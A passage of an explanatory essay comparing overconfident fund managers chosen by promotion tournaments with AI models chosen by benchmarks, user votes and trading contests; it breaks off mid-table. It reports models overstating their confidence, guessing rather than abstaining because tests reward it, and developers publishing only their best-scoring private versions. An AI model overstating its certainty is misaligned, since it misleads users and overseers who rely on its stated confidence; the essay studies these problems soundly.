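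Successful managers might trade more for reasons other than overconfidence, and Pütz and Ruenzi examined four:

| Rival explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Managers adjust their fund's risk to defend or improve its rank | Allow for changes in the fund's volatility | The extra trading remains |
| New money forces a growing fund into different shares | Look only at small funds, funds that buy large companies, and funds with no net inflow | The extra trading remains |
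| Managers correctly learn that they are skilled | Compare later returns of winners who trade a lot and winners who trade little | Those who trade a lot do worse |
| Fund companies let successful managers trade more freely | The same comparison | Those who trade a lot do worse |

The last two tests are less convincing than the first two. Among the best-performing tenth of funds, those that traded more than the median later earned between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points a year less than the others. But Pütz and Ruenzi sorted these funds by how much they traded, not by how much their trading had increased, so some may always have traded heavily, whatever their results. The comparison suggests that heavy trading lowers a successful fund's returns, but it doesn't show that success caused the heavy trading.

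Managers did not trade significantly more after a good year for the market as a whole. They seem to have taken credit for beating other funds but not for a general rise in prices. The German forecasters' average range, by contrast, narrowed after the DAX had risen. That may have been reasonable, because share prices are usually less volatile when they are rising.

Turnover is only a proxy for overconfidence. But if Pütz and Ruenzi are right, a company that promotes people right after an excellent year is promoting them when success has made them most overconfident.

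### Taking risks to catch up

Fund managers may also take more risk because of how their companies pay them. Investors put most of their new money into funds that finish the year near the top, and a manager's pay usually rises with the size of the fund. A manager who is behind in June therefore stands to gain a lot of pay by catching up and to lose little by falling further behind. In 1996, Brown, Harlow and Starks found that funds with poor midyear results increased their risk more over the rest of the year than the leaders did. Later studies confirmed the pattern in some periods but not in others.

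Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2008), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking*, suggest that one reason for the disagreement is that a manager who falls too far behind may lose her job. Suppose she trails the leading funds by 10 percentage points at the end of June. If the change in that gap over the next six months has a standard deviation of 5 points, she has about a 2% chance of catching up. If she doubles the standard deviation by taking more risk, her chance rises to 16%, but so does her chance of falling at least another 10 points behind.

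If catching up would earn her $500,000 and being dismissed for falling that far behind would cost her $200,000, the extra risk is worth about $41,000 to her on average. If the amounts were swapped, the risk would cost her about $41,000 on average. In a rising market, investors have more money to put into successful funds, and a dismissed manager can easily find another job. In a falling market, there is little new money, companies close their weaker funds, and jobs are scarce.

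Kempf and colleagues used nearly 19,000 yearly records of American funds from 1980 to 2003 to study how managers changed their risk after midyear. They estimated each manager's intended risk from the shares the fund held, because a fund's returns can become more volatile without any decision by its manager. Managers who were behind at midyear increased their risk more than the leaders did in rising markets and less than the leaders did in falling ones. The difference was larger when the market rose or fell more sharply.

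These managers need not have misjudged anything. This is an incentive effect, like the one in Kirchler and colleagues' experiments with rankings.

### Dismissal for poor results

In Goel and Thakor's contest, a manager with a very bad result is no worse off than one with a mediocre result, because both miss the promotion. Fund managers, especially young ones, can also lose their jobs. Chevalier and Ellison, in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (1999), followed 453 people who each ran an American growth fund or growth-and-income fund alone at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. They counted a manager as dismissed if she lost her fund and was not managing more money by the next year. By this measure, 15.5% of managers were dismissed each year, although some of them probably left by choice.

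For managers under 45, trailing the market affected the chance of dismissal much more than beating it did. Each percentage point below the market raised that chance by about 1.7 points, while each point above it lowered the chance by only 0.3. Returns are adjusted for how far the fund moves with the market. The next table applies these figures to managers who would otherwise match the market but take a gamble with equal chances of finishing 5 points above or below it.

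| Manager's age | Change in chance of dismissal if the gamble fails | If it succeeds | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | +8.6 points | −1.6 points | +3.5 points |
| 45 or over | +1.2 points | −2.0 points | −0.4 points |

Chevalier and Ellison suggest that companies are still finding out how good their younger managers are, so one bad year changes a company's opinion of a younger manager more than its opinion of an older one. Older managers may also be harder to remove.

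Fund companies seem to punish unusual choices as well as bad results. Among 35-year-old managers who trailed the market by the same amount, one whose mix of industries was one standard deviation further from the typical fund's was 4.5 percentage points more likely to be dismissed than one with an ordinary portfolio. Among those who beat the market, the difference was 2 points, which could be due to chance. Unusual bets could get even successful managers into trouble. Jeff Vinik, who ran Fidelity's flagship Magellan fund, beat 80% of growth funds in 1995 with a large bet on technology shares. He left in 1996, after the press had criticized that bet and a later move into cash and bonds.

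Young managers behaved as if they knew this. They took less unsystematic risk, which comes from a fund's own choices rather than from movements of the whole market. A manager ten years older than average took about 7% more of it than the average manager. Younger managers' portfolios were also more similar to those of other managers.

An overprecise manager would try to be equally careful but fail, because she underestimates her portfolio's risk. Suppose that two equally able young managers match the market on average. The calibrated manager's yearly results have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around the market's. The overprecise manager intends to take the same risk but underestimates it as badly as the currency dealers did, so her results have a standard deviation of 10 points. Chevalier and Ellison's estimates imply that her yearly chance of dismissal is about 2.8 percentage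 points higher than his. If his is 14%, he has a 47% chance of keeping his job for five years, and she has a 40% chance. Her overall chance of promotion then equals his only if she is about 1.2 times as likely as he is to be promoted after surviving.

Whether she can manage this depends on how much an outstanding result improves her chance of promotion. If twenty survivors competed and the company promoted whoever had the best single-year result, doubling her risk would make her more than four times as likely to win as any one calibrated rival. Dismissal on this scale would barely reduce that advantage. Only a much harsher rule, such as dismissing everyone who ever has the worst possible result, could cancel it.

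However, fund companies do not seem to have held such contests for the managers in this study. Chevalier and Ellison estimate that beating the market by another 10 percentage points raised a manager's probability of promotion by only about one percentage point, and even that increase could be due to chance. If promotion depends so little on results, the overconfident manager's best years barely help her get promoted while her worst years can still get her fired, so her higher risk of dismissal is enough to put her at a disadvantage.

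A 35-year-old fund manager who beat the market with an unusual mix of industries was 1.9 percentage points more likely to be promoted than one who beat it with an ordinary mix. This is a large increase on the average promotion rate of 2.8% a year, but the estimate is based on only 38 promotions. If an unusual mix has an even chance of success, choosing it raises her chance of promotion by about 1 percentage point and her chance of dismissal by about 3.

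These managers had already reached some of the best jobs in their companies, so they had more to lose than to gain. Many fund managers start with smaller funds that invest in a single industry. Chevalier and Ellison point out that the incentives may be quite different at these funds, and a contest that favours risk-takers could take place before managers reach a growth fund.

### Who gets promoted?

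In *Performance Isn't Everything*, a much larger study, Barber, Scherbina and Schlusche (2014) examined managers at all these levels. They later extended their data to 12,669 managers between 1992 and 2016. They counted a manager as promoted if she gained more funds to run than she lost. Returns and inflows of new money largely determined who was promoted, so the kind of selection that Goel and Thakor describe could occur. Barber and colleagues adjusted returns for market risk and ranked each fund against others of the same type. A manager could not rise in these rankings just by holding more shares in a rising market, as De Long and colleagues' overconfident traders do, but she could still rise through a few lucky bets.

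Neither this study nor Chevalier and Ellison's measured overconfidence, so neither shows that fund managers win promotion because they are overconfident. Pütz and Ruenzi measured it indirectly, through trading, but did not examine who was promoted. None of the three studies links a fund manager's measured overconfidence to a later promotion, which is the step that matters most to the tournament story.

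The careers of men and women offer some indirect evidence. Women's returns were less volatile than those of other managers with the same type of fund, and among managers in sole charge of a fund, they were no lower on average. In Oberlechner and Osler's survey, women were less overconfident than men by both measures. If fund companies promoted whoever had the best results, men should win more often than equally able women because men's returns vary more. Barber and colleagues found that women did win fewer promotions and were more likely to leave the industry early.

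But risk-taking cannot be the whole explanation. Barber and colleagues also identified 139 groups of men and women who had started running the same fund in the same month, with no earlier record as fund managers. Everyone in a group had the same results and had taken the same risks. The women were still about 10 percentage points more likely than the men to lose the job without getting another fund. Their employers may have given the men more credit for shared work, or the men may have seemed more confident.

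## AI systems chosen by test scores and user votes

Organizations often choose AI systems the way large firms choose managers, by ranking the candidates and taking one from the top. A developer trains several versions of a system and releases the one with the best results. Buyers then pick from the systems on the market, often using public rankings. If overconfidence improves a system's rank, either choice could make it common, even if no one wants it.

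Some rankings of AI models are based on test scores and others on user votes. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe 6,000 factual questions that their company, Artificial Analysis, uses to compare models. On Chatbot Arena, a popular website, people type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines the site's records, which covered 243 models.

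### Which conditions carry over

AI systems compete under some of the conditions that favour Goel and Thakor's overconfident managers. There are many rivals, the reward for coming first is large, and luck affects the results. For example, if a system has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on a test of 100 questions will have a standard deviation of 4.6 points.

Risk is much harder to hide in an AI system than in a manager's record, because anyone with access to the system can run it again, while a board can't have a manager build the same factory ten times. When Jackson and colleagues repeated their test ten times with a sample of models, the scores barely changed. *Blind Spots* (2026) also uses repetition to compare models' confidence with their results. Its researchers ask each model five times how likely it is to complete a task, then count its successes over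 repeated attempts.

Running the same questions again cannot show that a system got lucky with the questions on the test. Tests can also miss rare failures. If a system makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 tasks, a trial of 1,000 tasks will miss it about 90% of the time.

On a test that marks each answer right or wrong, a system has little control over the spread of its score. If it averages 70 correct answers out of 100 and its errors are independent, the standard deviation cannot exceed 4.6 points, however boldly it answers. It therefore can't win the way the manager in Goel and Thakor's model does, by having the same average as its rivals but a much wider spread.

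| Condition | Managers competing for promotion | AI systems in a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| More than two candidates | Usual in the lower ranks | Usual |
| Prize for first place | One post | More customers, though several systems can succeed at once |
| Luck in results | Large, because each manager has few results | Small on long tests, larger on short ones and in votes |
| Control over risk | Managers choose their projects | Little on right-or-wrong tests |
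| Hidden risk | The board sees each project once | Buyers can rerun the system, but may miss rare failures |
| Penalty for bad results | Possible dismissal | Often none, because a wrong answer costs no more than a blank |
| Decision to enter | Often the candidate's own | The developer's |
| Effect of winning | Success may raise confidence | None on a fixed version, but developers can train the next one on the results |

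### Points for guessing

Many tests help an overconfident system more simply, by raising its average score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that AI systems state falsehoods confidently partly because developers optimize them for tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit.

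Suppose two systems take a test of 100 questions and each can reliably answer 60. One answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, with a 20% chance of being right each time, and scores 68 on average. The guesser fails to score higher only if all 40 guesses are wrong, which would happen about once in 7,500 tests. A longer test would make its lead even more certain, and in this it resembles Hirshleifer and Luo's overconfident traders.

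If the test takes off one point for each error, the guesser loses 32 points and falls to 36. Kalai and colleagues give a general rule for setting the penalty. A test that should reward answers only when the system is more than t confident must take off

t / (1 − t)

points for each error. A system whose answer has probability p of being right then gains, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. The two systems in the example would score as follows:

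| Confidence needed to answer (t) | Points off per error | System that abstains | System that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 68 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 60 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 36 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −28 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −220 |

### Gambling or misjudging

A system that guesses on a test need not be overconfident. If it has a 20% chance of guessing correctly and estimates that chance at 20%, it is calibrated and answers only because a guess can raise its score. This is the incentive effect, but it comes from developers optimizing the system for the test rather than from a manager wanting a raise. An overconfident system might estimate the same chance at 80%, and would answer even if each error lost it a point. The two would get the same score on an ordinary test, which doesn't penalize errors.

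One way to tell them apart is to state the penalty in the question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, did this with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first tested two OpenAI models without stating a penalty. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen o4-mini, even though it made almost four times as many errors.

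When the researchers told both models that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. Its lower score at first was due to abstaining rather than to having less knowledge. The answers it added were right only about 9% of the time, so abstaining on those questions had been sensible.

The researchers also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, four of the leading models of the time. Some of the models' errors came from not being told the scoring rule. When the instructions said that a wrong answer would lose as many points as a correct one would gain, GPT-5's net score rose from 5 to 18 points out of 100, and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. But when the instructions said to answer only above 75% or 90% confidence, all four models scored below zero. At the 75% threshold, a negative score means fewer than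 75% of the answers a model gave were right. The models either overestimated their chances of being right or failed to follow the instruction.

The same experiment shows how a developer could end up choosing the less careful version of its own system. The researchers added a simple check, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table gives the results when no rule was stated. Net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

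| Model | Accuracy without the check | Accuracy with it | Net score without the check | Net score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 |

Developers would reject the check for all four models if they chose by accuracy, but adopt it for all four if they chose by net score. Both versions of each model have the same knowledge, so comparing them is close to comparing equally able rivals, which studies of managers can rarely do. But the comparison is of how readily the versions answer, and a version that answers more readily may not be misjudging its chances of being right.

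### Training for reward

Training itself can weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. In supervised training, a model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that supervised training matches a model's probabilities to the data, while reinforcement learning leaves the model less well calibrated because it pushes it towards whatever earns the most reward.

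Suppose answer A is right 70% of the time for some type of question and answer B is right the other 30%. A model that matches the data gives A a probability of 70%, which is also the correct confidence. If it picks answers with those probabilities, it is right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that always picks A is right 70% of the time. Rewarding correct answers therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, which is far too high if read as the model's confidence in A.

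*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with supervised training. Models trained by reinforcement learning were about 3% more accurate on average, but most of their confidence values stayed close to 100%. They had been almost as overconfident before this training, so it neither created nor fixed the problem. Supervised training produced more reliable confidence but smaller gains in accuracy. A developer who selected for accuracy would again have kept the more overconfident model.

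Developers can avoid this trade-off. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also finds severe overconfidence after ordinary reinforcement learning, but it describes a method that trains reasoning and confidence separately and produces a much more balanced range of confidence.

### What raters prefer

People who vote on answers often cannot check the facts and may go by how sure an answer sounds. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports an experiment in which people judged generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. They preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted their judgments of how many errors an answer contained. Similarly, the panels that rated Ronay and colleagues' candidates slightly favoured confident body language.

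Raters may dislike doubt more than they like certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined sets of human comparisons for expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", and of doubt, such as "I think". Expressions of certainty were slightly more common in the losing answers, contrary to what the researchers expected, and the raters' bias was against expressions of doubt. The same pattern appeared in a reward model, a program that predicts human preferences and that developers use to train other systems. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements with added certainty 0.82.

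Confidence stated as a number seems to have a different effect from confidence expressed in words. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models on identical answers with either a high or a low confidence score attached. Every reward model preferred the high score, some much more strongly than others. A system trained to maximize their rewards would learn to report high confidence whether or not its answers were right.

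Even a mild dislike of doubt among voters could affect a ranking. If two systems are equally good but one expresses doubt in a fifth of its answers, and voters choose those answers only 40% of the time, that system will win 48% of the votes overall. On the Arena's scale, where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes, it will finish about 14 points behind. Among closely matched systems, that could lower its rank by several places.

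To correct for some superficial preferences, the Arena's main ranking has adjusted since May 2025 for answer length, headers, lists and bold type (*RSI Arena*, 2026), but it does not adjust for confident wording.

Voters may have some reason to distrust answers that express doubt. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), these answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and other answers 40.2% of the time, so a voter who knew nothing about the subject would do better to pick an answer that expressed no doubt. But 75.3% of wrong answers also expressed no doubt, so wording is a weak guide to accuracy. If voters punish the few honest warnings that systems give, developers who train on those votes will produce systems that give even fewer.

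Training on votes can greatly increase how often a model wins comparisons. Singh and colleagues trained several versions of a model on different mixtures of data and tested them on questions like the Arena's. The win rate rose from 23.5% for the version trained without Arena data to 49.9% for the version whose training data was 70% from the Arena. They did not measure how much of this gain came from confident wording.

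### Overrating the winner

Whoever chooses the top-ranked system can also be overconfident about it, even if the system itself is perfectly calibrated. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who estimate the value of several options and take the one with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than they estimated, because the highest estimate is usually one that luck has pushed up. The reference article *Optimizer's curse* quotes the paper's example of three equally good options. If each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one, the highest will be 0.85 too high on average.

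Suppose ten systems all have a true accuracy of 70% and each takes a 100-question test. The highest score will be about 77% on average. A buyer who trusts that score will expect about 23 errors in the next 100 answers but get about 30. With 6,000 questions, the highest score would be only about 71%.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the value expected before the test. The correction is larger when the systems differ less in true accuracy. If true accuracy averages 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points, a score of 77% on the short test implies a true accuracy of about 72%. If the standard deviation is 10 points, it implies about 76%. The buyer can also test the winner again on new questions.

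Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in a correction to their simulations that the expected disappointment with the chosen option shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Buyers should therefore be most sceptical of a winner's score when the leading systems are nearly tied.

Singh and colleagues report that the Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. They found 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor whose models appear on the Arena, but they also directly tested how choosing among versions affects the published score.

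Two identical copies of a Cohere model, submitted under different names, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The margin of error was about 20 points either way, so two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average. If a developer submitted 27 identical copies and published the best score, luck alone would raise that score by about 20 points. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, although their margins of error overlap.

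When the versions really differ in quality, the practice is more useful to developers and less misleading to buyers. In one of the paper's simulations, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, though elsewhere the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions. If the versions' true scores vary with a standard deviation of 25 points and the margin of error is as wide as in the Cohere test, only about 8 points of a gain of about 50 would be luck. The rest would come from choosing a version that voters really prefer, whether or not their reasons are good.

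### How well calibrated are leading systems?

In most recent measurements, the top-ranked AI systems are better calibrated than those ranked below them, though the results vary a lot between tasks. If rankings strongly favoured overconfidence, the top systems should be worse calibrated.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models from 2024 and 2025. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% correct, so they overestimated their accuracy. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as Moore and Healy's model would predict. Don Moore, of Moore and Healy, is also a co-author of this study.

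In one test, models had to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die, and say how likely the guess was to be within a certain number of years of the actual age. The researchers could calculate the true probabilities from official life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models were 34.2% confident on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. Across the whole test, the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, were 53.5% confident and had a 54.2% chance of being right. The ordinary chat models were 66.5% confident and had a 52.8% chance of being right.

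Newer models show similar variety:

| Task | System | Stated confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Six sets of questions (Michael and colleagues) | 11 models from 2024 and 2025 | +9 points |
| Spotting AI-generated portraits | Llama 4 Maverick | +29 points |
| Spotting AI-generated portraits | GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.1 points |
| Answering questions as an agent | GPT-5.6 Sol | +16 points |

The portrait results come from *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which found that most models tested in June were overconfident, while the leading models added in July were nearly calibrated. The last row is from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but answered correctly about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the simpler version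 of that task. Across six developers' models, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80% or more. The same system can therefore look well calibrated on one task and badly overconfident on another.

More capable systems may also look better calibrated without being any better at judging when they are right. A system that always reports 90% confidence is 30 points overconfident if it gets 60% of its answers right, but perfectly calibrated if it gets 90% right. The portrait study therefore also compares each model's confidence when right with its confidence when wrong. The difference was at most 7.8 points among the June models, 8.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 12.4 for the best July model, a real but modest improvement.

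ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score. This is a proper scoring rule that averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A system that says 80% scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). The larger model did better than the smaller one in every family, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

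The researchers stress that a more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated, but the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also tied for the best Brier score. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence each time. They may not all be badly calibrated, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A system that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. But no calibrated system can score worse than 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, was overconfident.

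Even the strongest systems have trouble predicting what they can do at the edge of their ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. Its estimates contained some information, since it had given a conjecture it settled a better chance than one it didn't in about 71% of such pairs. But a system can rank problems fairly well and still be far too optimistic about all of them. The optimizer's curse applies here too, because a system that keeps only the problems with high estimates will tend to keep those it has overestimated.

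### Tests that penalize wrong answers

Some rankings now discourage guessing. In their test, Jackson and colleagues instruct models to answer only if they are confident, and subtract one point for each error. When they introduced the test in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate models, with 39% right. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right but had the highest net score, 4.8, because it made fewer errors.

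A year later, the winner still changed when wrong answers were penalized. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54 to Fable 5.1's 46. These figures imply that Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong, so it ranks ahead of Fable 5.1 whenever the penalty exceeds roughly half a point per error.

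A test that penalizes errors can also reward too much caution. Jackson and colleagues point out that a system that refused every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. Claude 4.5 Haiku, which got 16% right, had a better net score than GPT-5. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) recalculated published results with various penalties and found eight pairs of models whose order reversed, including one in which a model with 16% accuracy overtook one with 39%. Whether the new order is better depends on how much harm an error does to the buyer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that answer from a company's documents, deducts four points per error, so answering raises a system's expected score only when its confidence is above 80%.

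These penalties will matter more if they affect the main rankings. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis added its test to version 4.0 of its overall index and removed three others, including MMLU-Pro, which gives no credit for "I don't know".

### Following the choice itself

No published study appears to have tracked whether overconfident AI systems are more likely to be selected. Kalai and colleagues (2026) argue that developers optimize for test scores when they choose data, designs and training methods, but they did not track any developer making these choices. The calibration studies compare systems of different ability, so they cannot show whether the more confident of two equally able systems is more likely to be selected.

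A developer could test whether selection favors overconfident versions by measuring the calibration of every candidate before choosing one, then comparing the released version with rejected versions of similar accuracy. This would be easier than studying managers, because the developer can keep the rejected versions and give them the same work as the winner. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison. Singh and colleagues, for example, could count Meta's private versions but could not see their scores.

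## AI systems in trading and forecasting contests

An AI system that trades can widen the spread of its possible scores by borrowing money and betting as heavily as the rules allow, while a system that answers right-or-wrong questions has little control over that spread. Trading contests between AI systems therefore resemble Goel and Thakor's tournament more closely than ordinary tests do.

### Alpha Arena

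The American startup Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, the best-known of these contests. In its first season, six language models traded cryptocurrencies for 17 days in October and November 2025, each with $10,000 of real money. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), all six received the same instructions and market data but no news, and could hold positions worth up to 20 times their stake. At that limit, a 5% fall in price wipes out the whole stake.

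Qwen3-Max won with a gain of 22%, and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 5%. The other four lost between 31% and 63%. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives different losses for those four, but it lists the same top two and also puts GPT-5 last. Qwen made only 43 trades and held nothing most of the time, but it tended to borrow heavily when it did trade. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 238 trades, and the fees added to its losses.

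Qwen won after making a few large bets, which fits the tournament explanation but doesn't show that it misjudged the odds. Nof1 explains in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that it gave every model the single goal of maximizing profit. A calibrated trader with that goal has no reason to avoid risk. To discourage recklessness, Nof1 also showed each model its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns.

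Later that autumn, eight models traded tokens linked to American technology shares in four two-week contests, each starting every contest with $10,000. One contest had the standard rules, one required a defensive style, one let the models see their rivals' results, and one allowed more borrowing. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable and that the models together lost about a third of the money.

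Grok 4.20 had the best result, a gain of 35% in the contest where it could see its rivals. It averaged 12% over all four contests, and so only about 5% over the other three. It placed 158 trades in the contest it won, while Qwen, under the same instructions, placed 1,418. Qwen had won the first season with hardly any trades, and an earlier version of Grok had lost 45% in that season. The market and some of the models changed between seasons, so the two seasons are weak evidence of whether winners keep their rank. Sina reports that the next season had not begun by late November 2026.

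### What 17 days can show

About nine days into the first season, DeepSeek and Qwen had both more than doubled their money. The blog post *Zero alpha* (2025) simulated traders who bet at random on the same coins, with similar borrowing and about as many trades. Roughly 10% of the simulations did as well as the leading model. If six such traders competed independently, at least one would do that well 47% of the time. Within another week, the two leaders had lost most of their gains.

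Even a good trader would have had little chance to show skill in 17 days. Suppose that five of six traders have no skill and the sixth has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1. If all six take the same risk and their returns are normally distributed, the skilled trader wins a 17-day contest 22% of the time, compared with 17% by luck. Doubling the risk helps more than this much skill. If nobody has any skill but one trader takes twice as much risk as the others, that trader wins 29% of the time.

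People who hear only about the winners will also overrate AI traders. According to ThinkAdvisor, the blog Flat Circle followed 11 such contests and found that at least one model made money in each, but the median model made money in only two.

### Longer tests

In *AI-Trader* (2025), six models traded American shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies live. Most had poor returns and controlled risk badly. Those that controlled risk better performed more consistently across the three markets. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found that models with high scores on Chatbot Arena were not necessarily better traders.

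A live market happens only once, so nobody can rerun these contests to see how much luck mattered. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, replayed three periods of the American stock market instead, releasing each headline only after the minute of its publication. Six models traded 56 large companies' shares, without borrowing, in a total of 91 runs. The table gives their average returns, in per cent, when Wang hid the companies' names and the dates:

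| Model | 2026 (rising) | 2022 (falling) | 2020 (crash and rebound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1 | +0.4 | +25.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8 | −3.7 | +0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2 | −5.3 | +16.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3 | −8.4 | +13.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4 | +1.4 | +7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | −1.6 | +10.6 |
| Fund tracking the S&P 500 | +12.1 | −18.6 | +17.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well in all three periods, but it had only one run in each. The order of the others changed a lot between periods. Claude Haiku 5.5 came fifth in the rising market and first in the falling one, when its returns hardly moved with the market.

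Wang then subtracted what each portfolio would have earned from its exposure to the market and to styles such as growth stocks. The remainder, called alpha, is the part that could reflect skill at picking shares. Chance could explain every run's alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year. The models' trades did about as well as buying or selling a random company in the same industry on the same day.

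These agents were fairly cautious, keeping on average only 57% of their money in shares during the 2026 rally. In 2020 they held 69% at the market's peak, 14% at its low, and only 42% at the end of June, after much of the recovery. An employer who ranked them by return in a rising market would tend to pick whichever kept the most money in shares, as De Long and colleagues' model of overconfident investors would suggest.

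Winners in a much larger group of agents also showed no sign of staying ahead. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied two platforms that their own company runs. On one, users created more than 500 trading agents between June and August 2026. The agents traded at live prices, mostly with practice money. An agent's rank in one period had a correlation of only 0.02 with its rank in the next. Agents with identical instructions and $10,000 starting balances ended about $3,500 apart.

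### Bets that ignore the risk

Barton and colleagues found a failure that resembles overprecision. They sorted 6,400 of the agents' bets into six groups by how volatile the price had been just before each bet. The median bet in every group was five times the money the agent had put behind it, although prices in the most volatile group moved almost six times as much as in the calmest. The exchange closed 0.7% of bets in the calmest group and 4.3% in the most volatile because losses had nearly used up the agents' money behind them.

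The agents bet as a trader who could not see differences in risk would, but their borrowing followed the risk setting that users chose for each agent and any figure that users wrote in their instructions. Barton and colleagues also had agents calculate, before each bet, how far the price could move before the exchange closed the bet. Agents that stated this distance bet just as much as those that did not, and they were forced out more often (5.8% of the time against 1.2%), though the calculation may have been more common before aggressive bets. An agent can state a risk correctly and still ignore it, so the size of its bets is poor evidence of what it believes.

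For *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026), the asset manager Elm Wealth had four AI models play a trading game ten times each. In the game, each player sees a front page of the *Wall Street Journal* and can bet on shares and bonds at the prices from before the news came out. The models were told to act as a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor. Their average bet on shares was between 7 and 12 times their wealth.

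Elm Wealth judged these bets by a standard rule. The standard deviation of returns that a player should accept equals the Sharpe ratio the player expects divided by the investor's risk aversion, which is about 3 for a typical investor. Claude's daily returns had a standard deviation of 33%, which would be right only if it expected a daily Sharpe ratio of 1.0. It achieved 0.31. Gemini's bets made sense only if it expected a ratio of about 1.16, and it achieved 0.02. Either the models greatly overestimated how well they would read the news, or they disregarded the investor's risk aversion. All four knew the principle, since they gave excellent answers when Elm Wealth asked them how much to bet on a biased coin.

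### Agents' predictions of their own success

Asking agents to predict their own results gives more direct evidence of overconfidence. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three leading models of the time attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of the same model then examined each solution and estimated the chance that it worked:

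| Model | Solutions that worked | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
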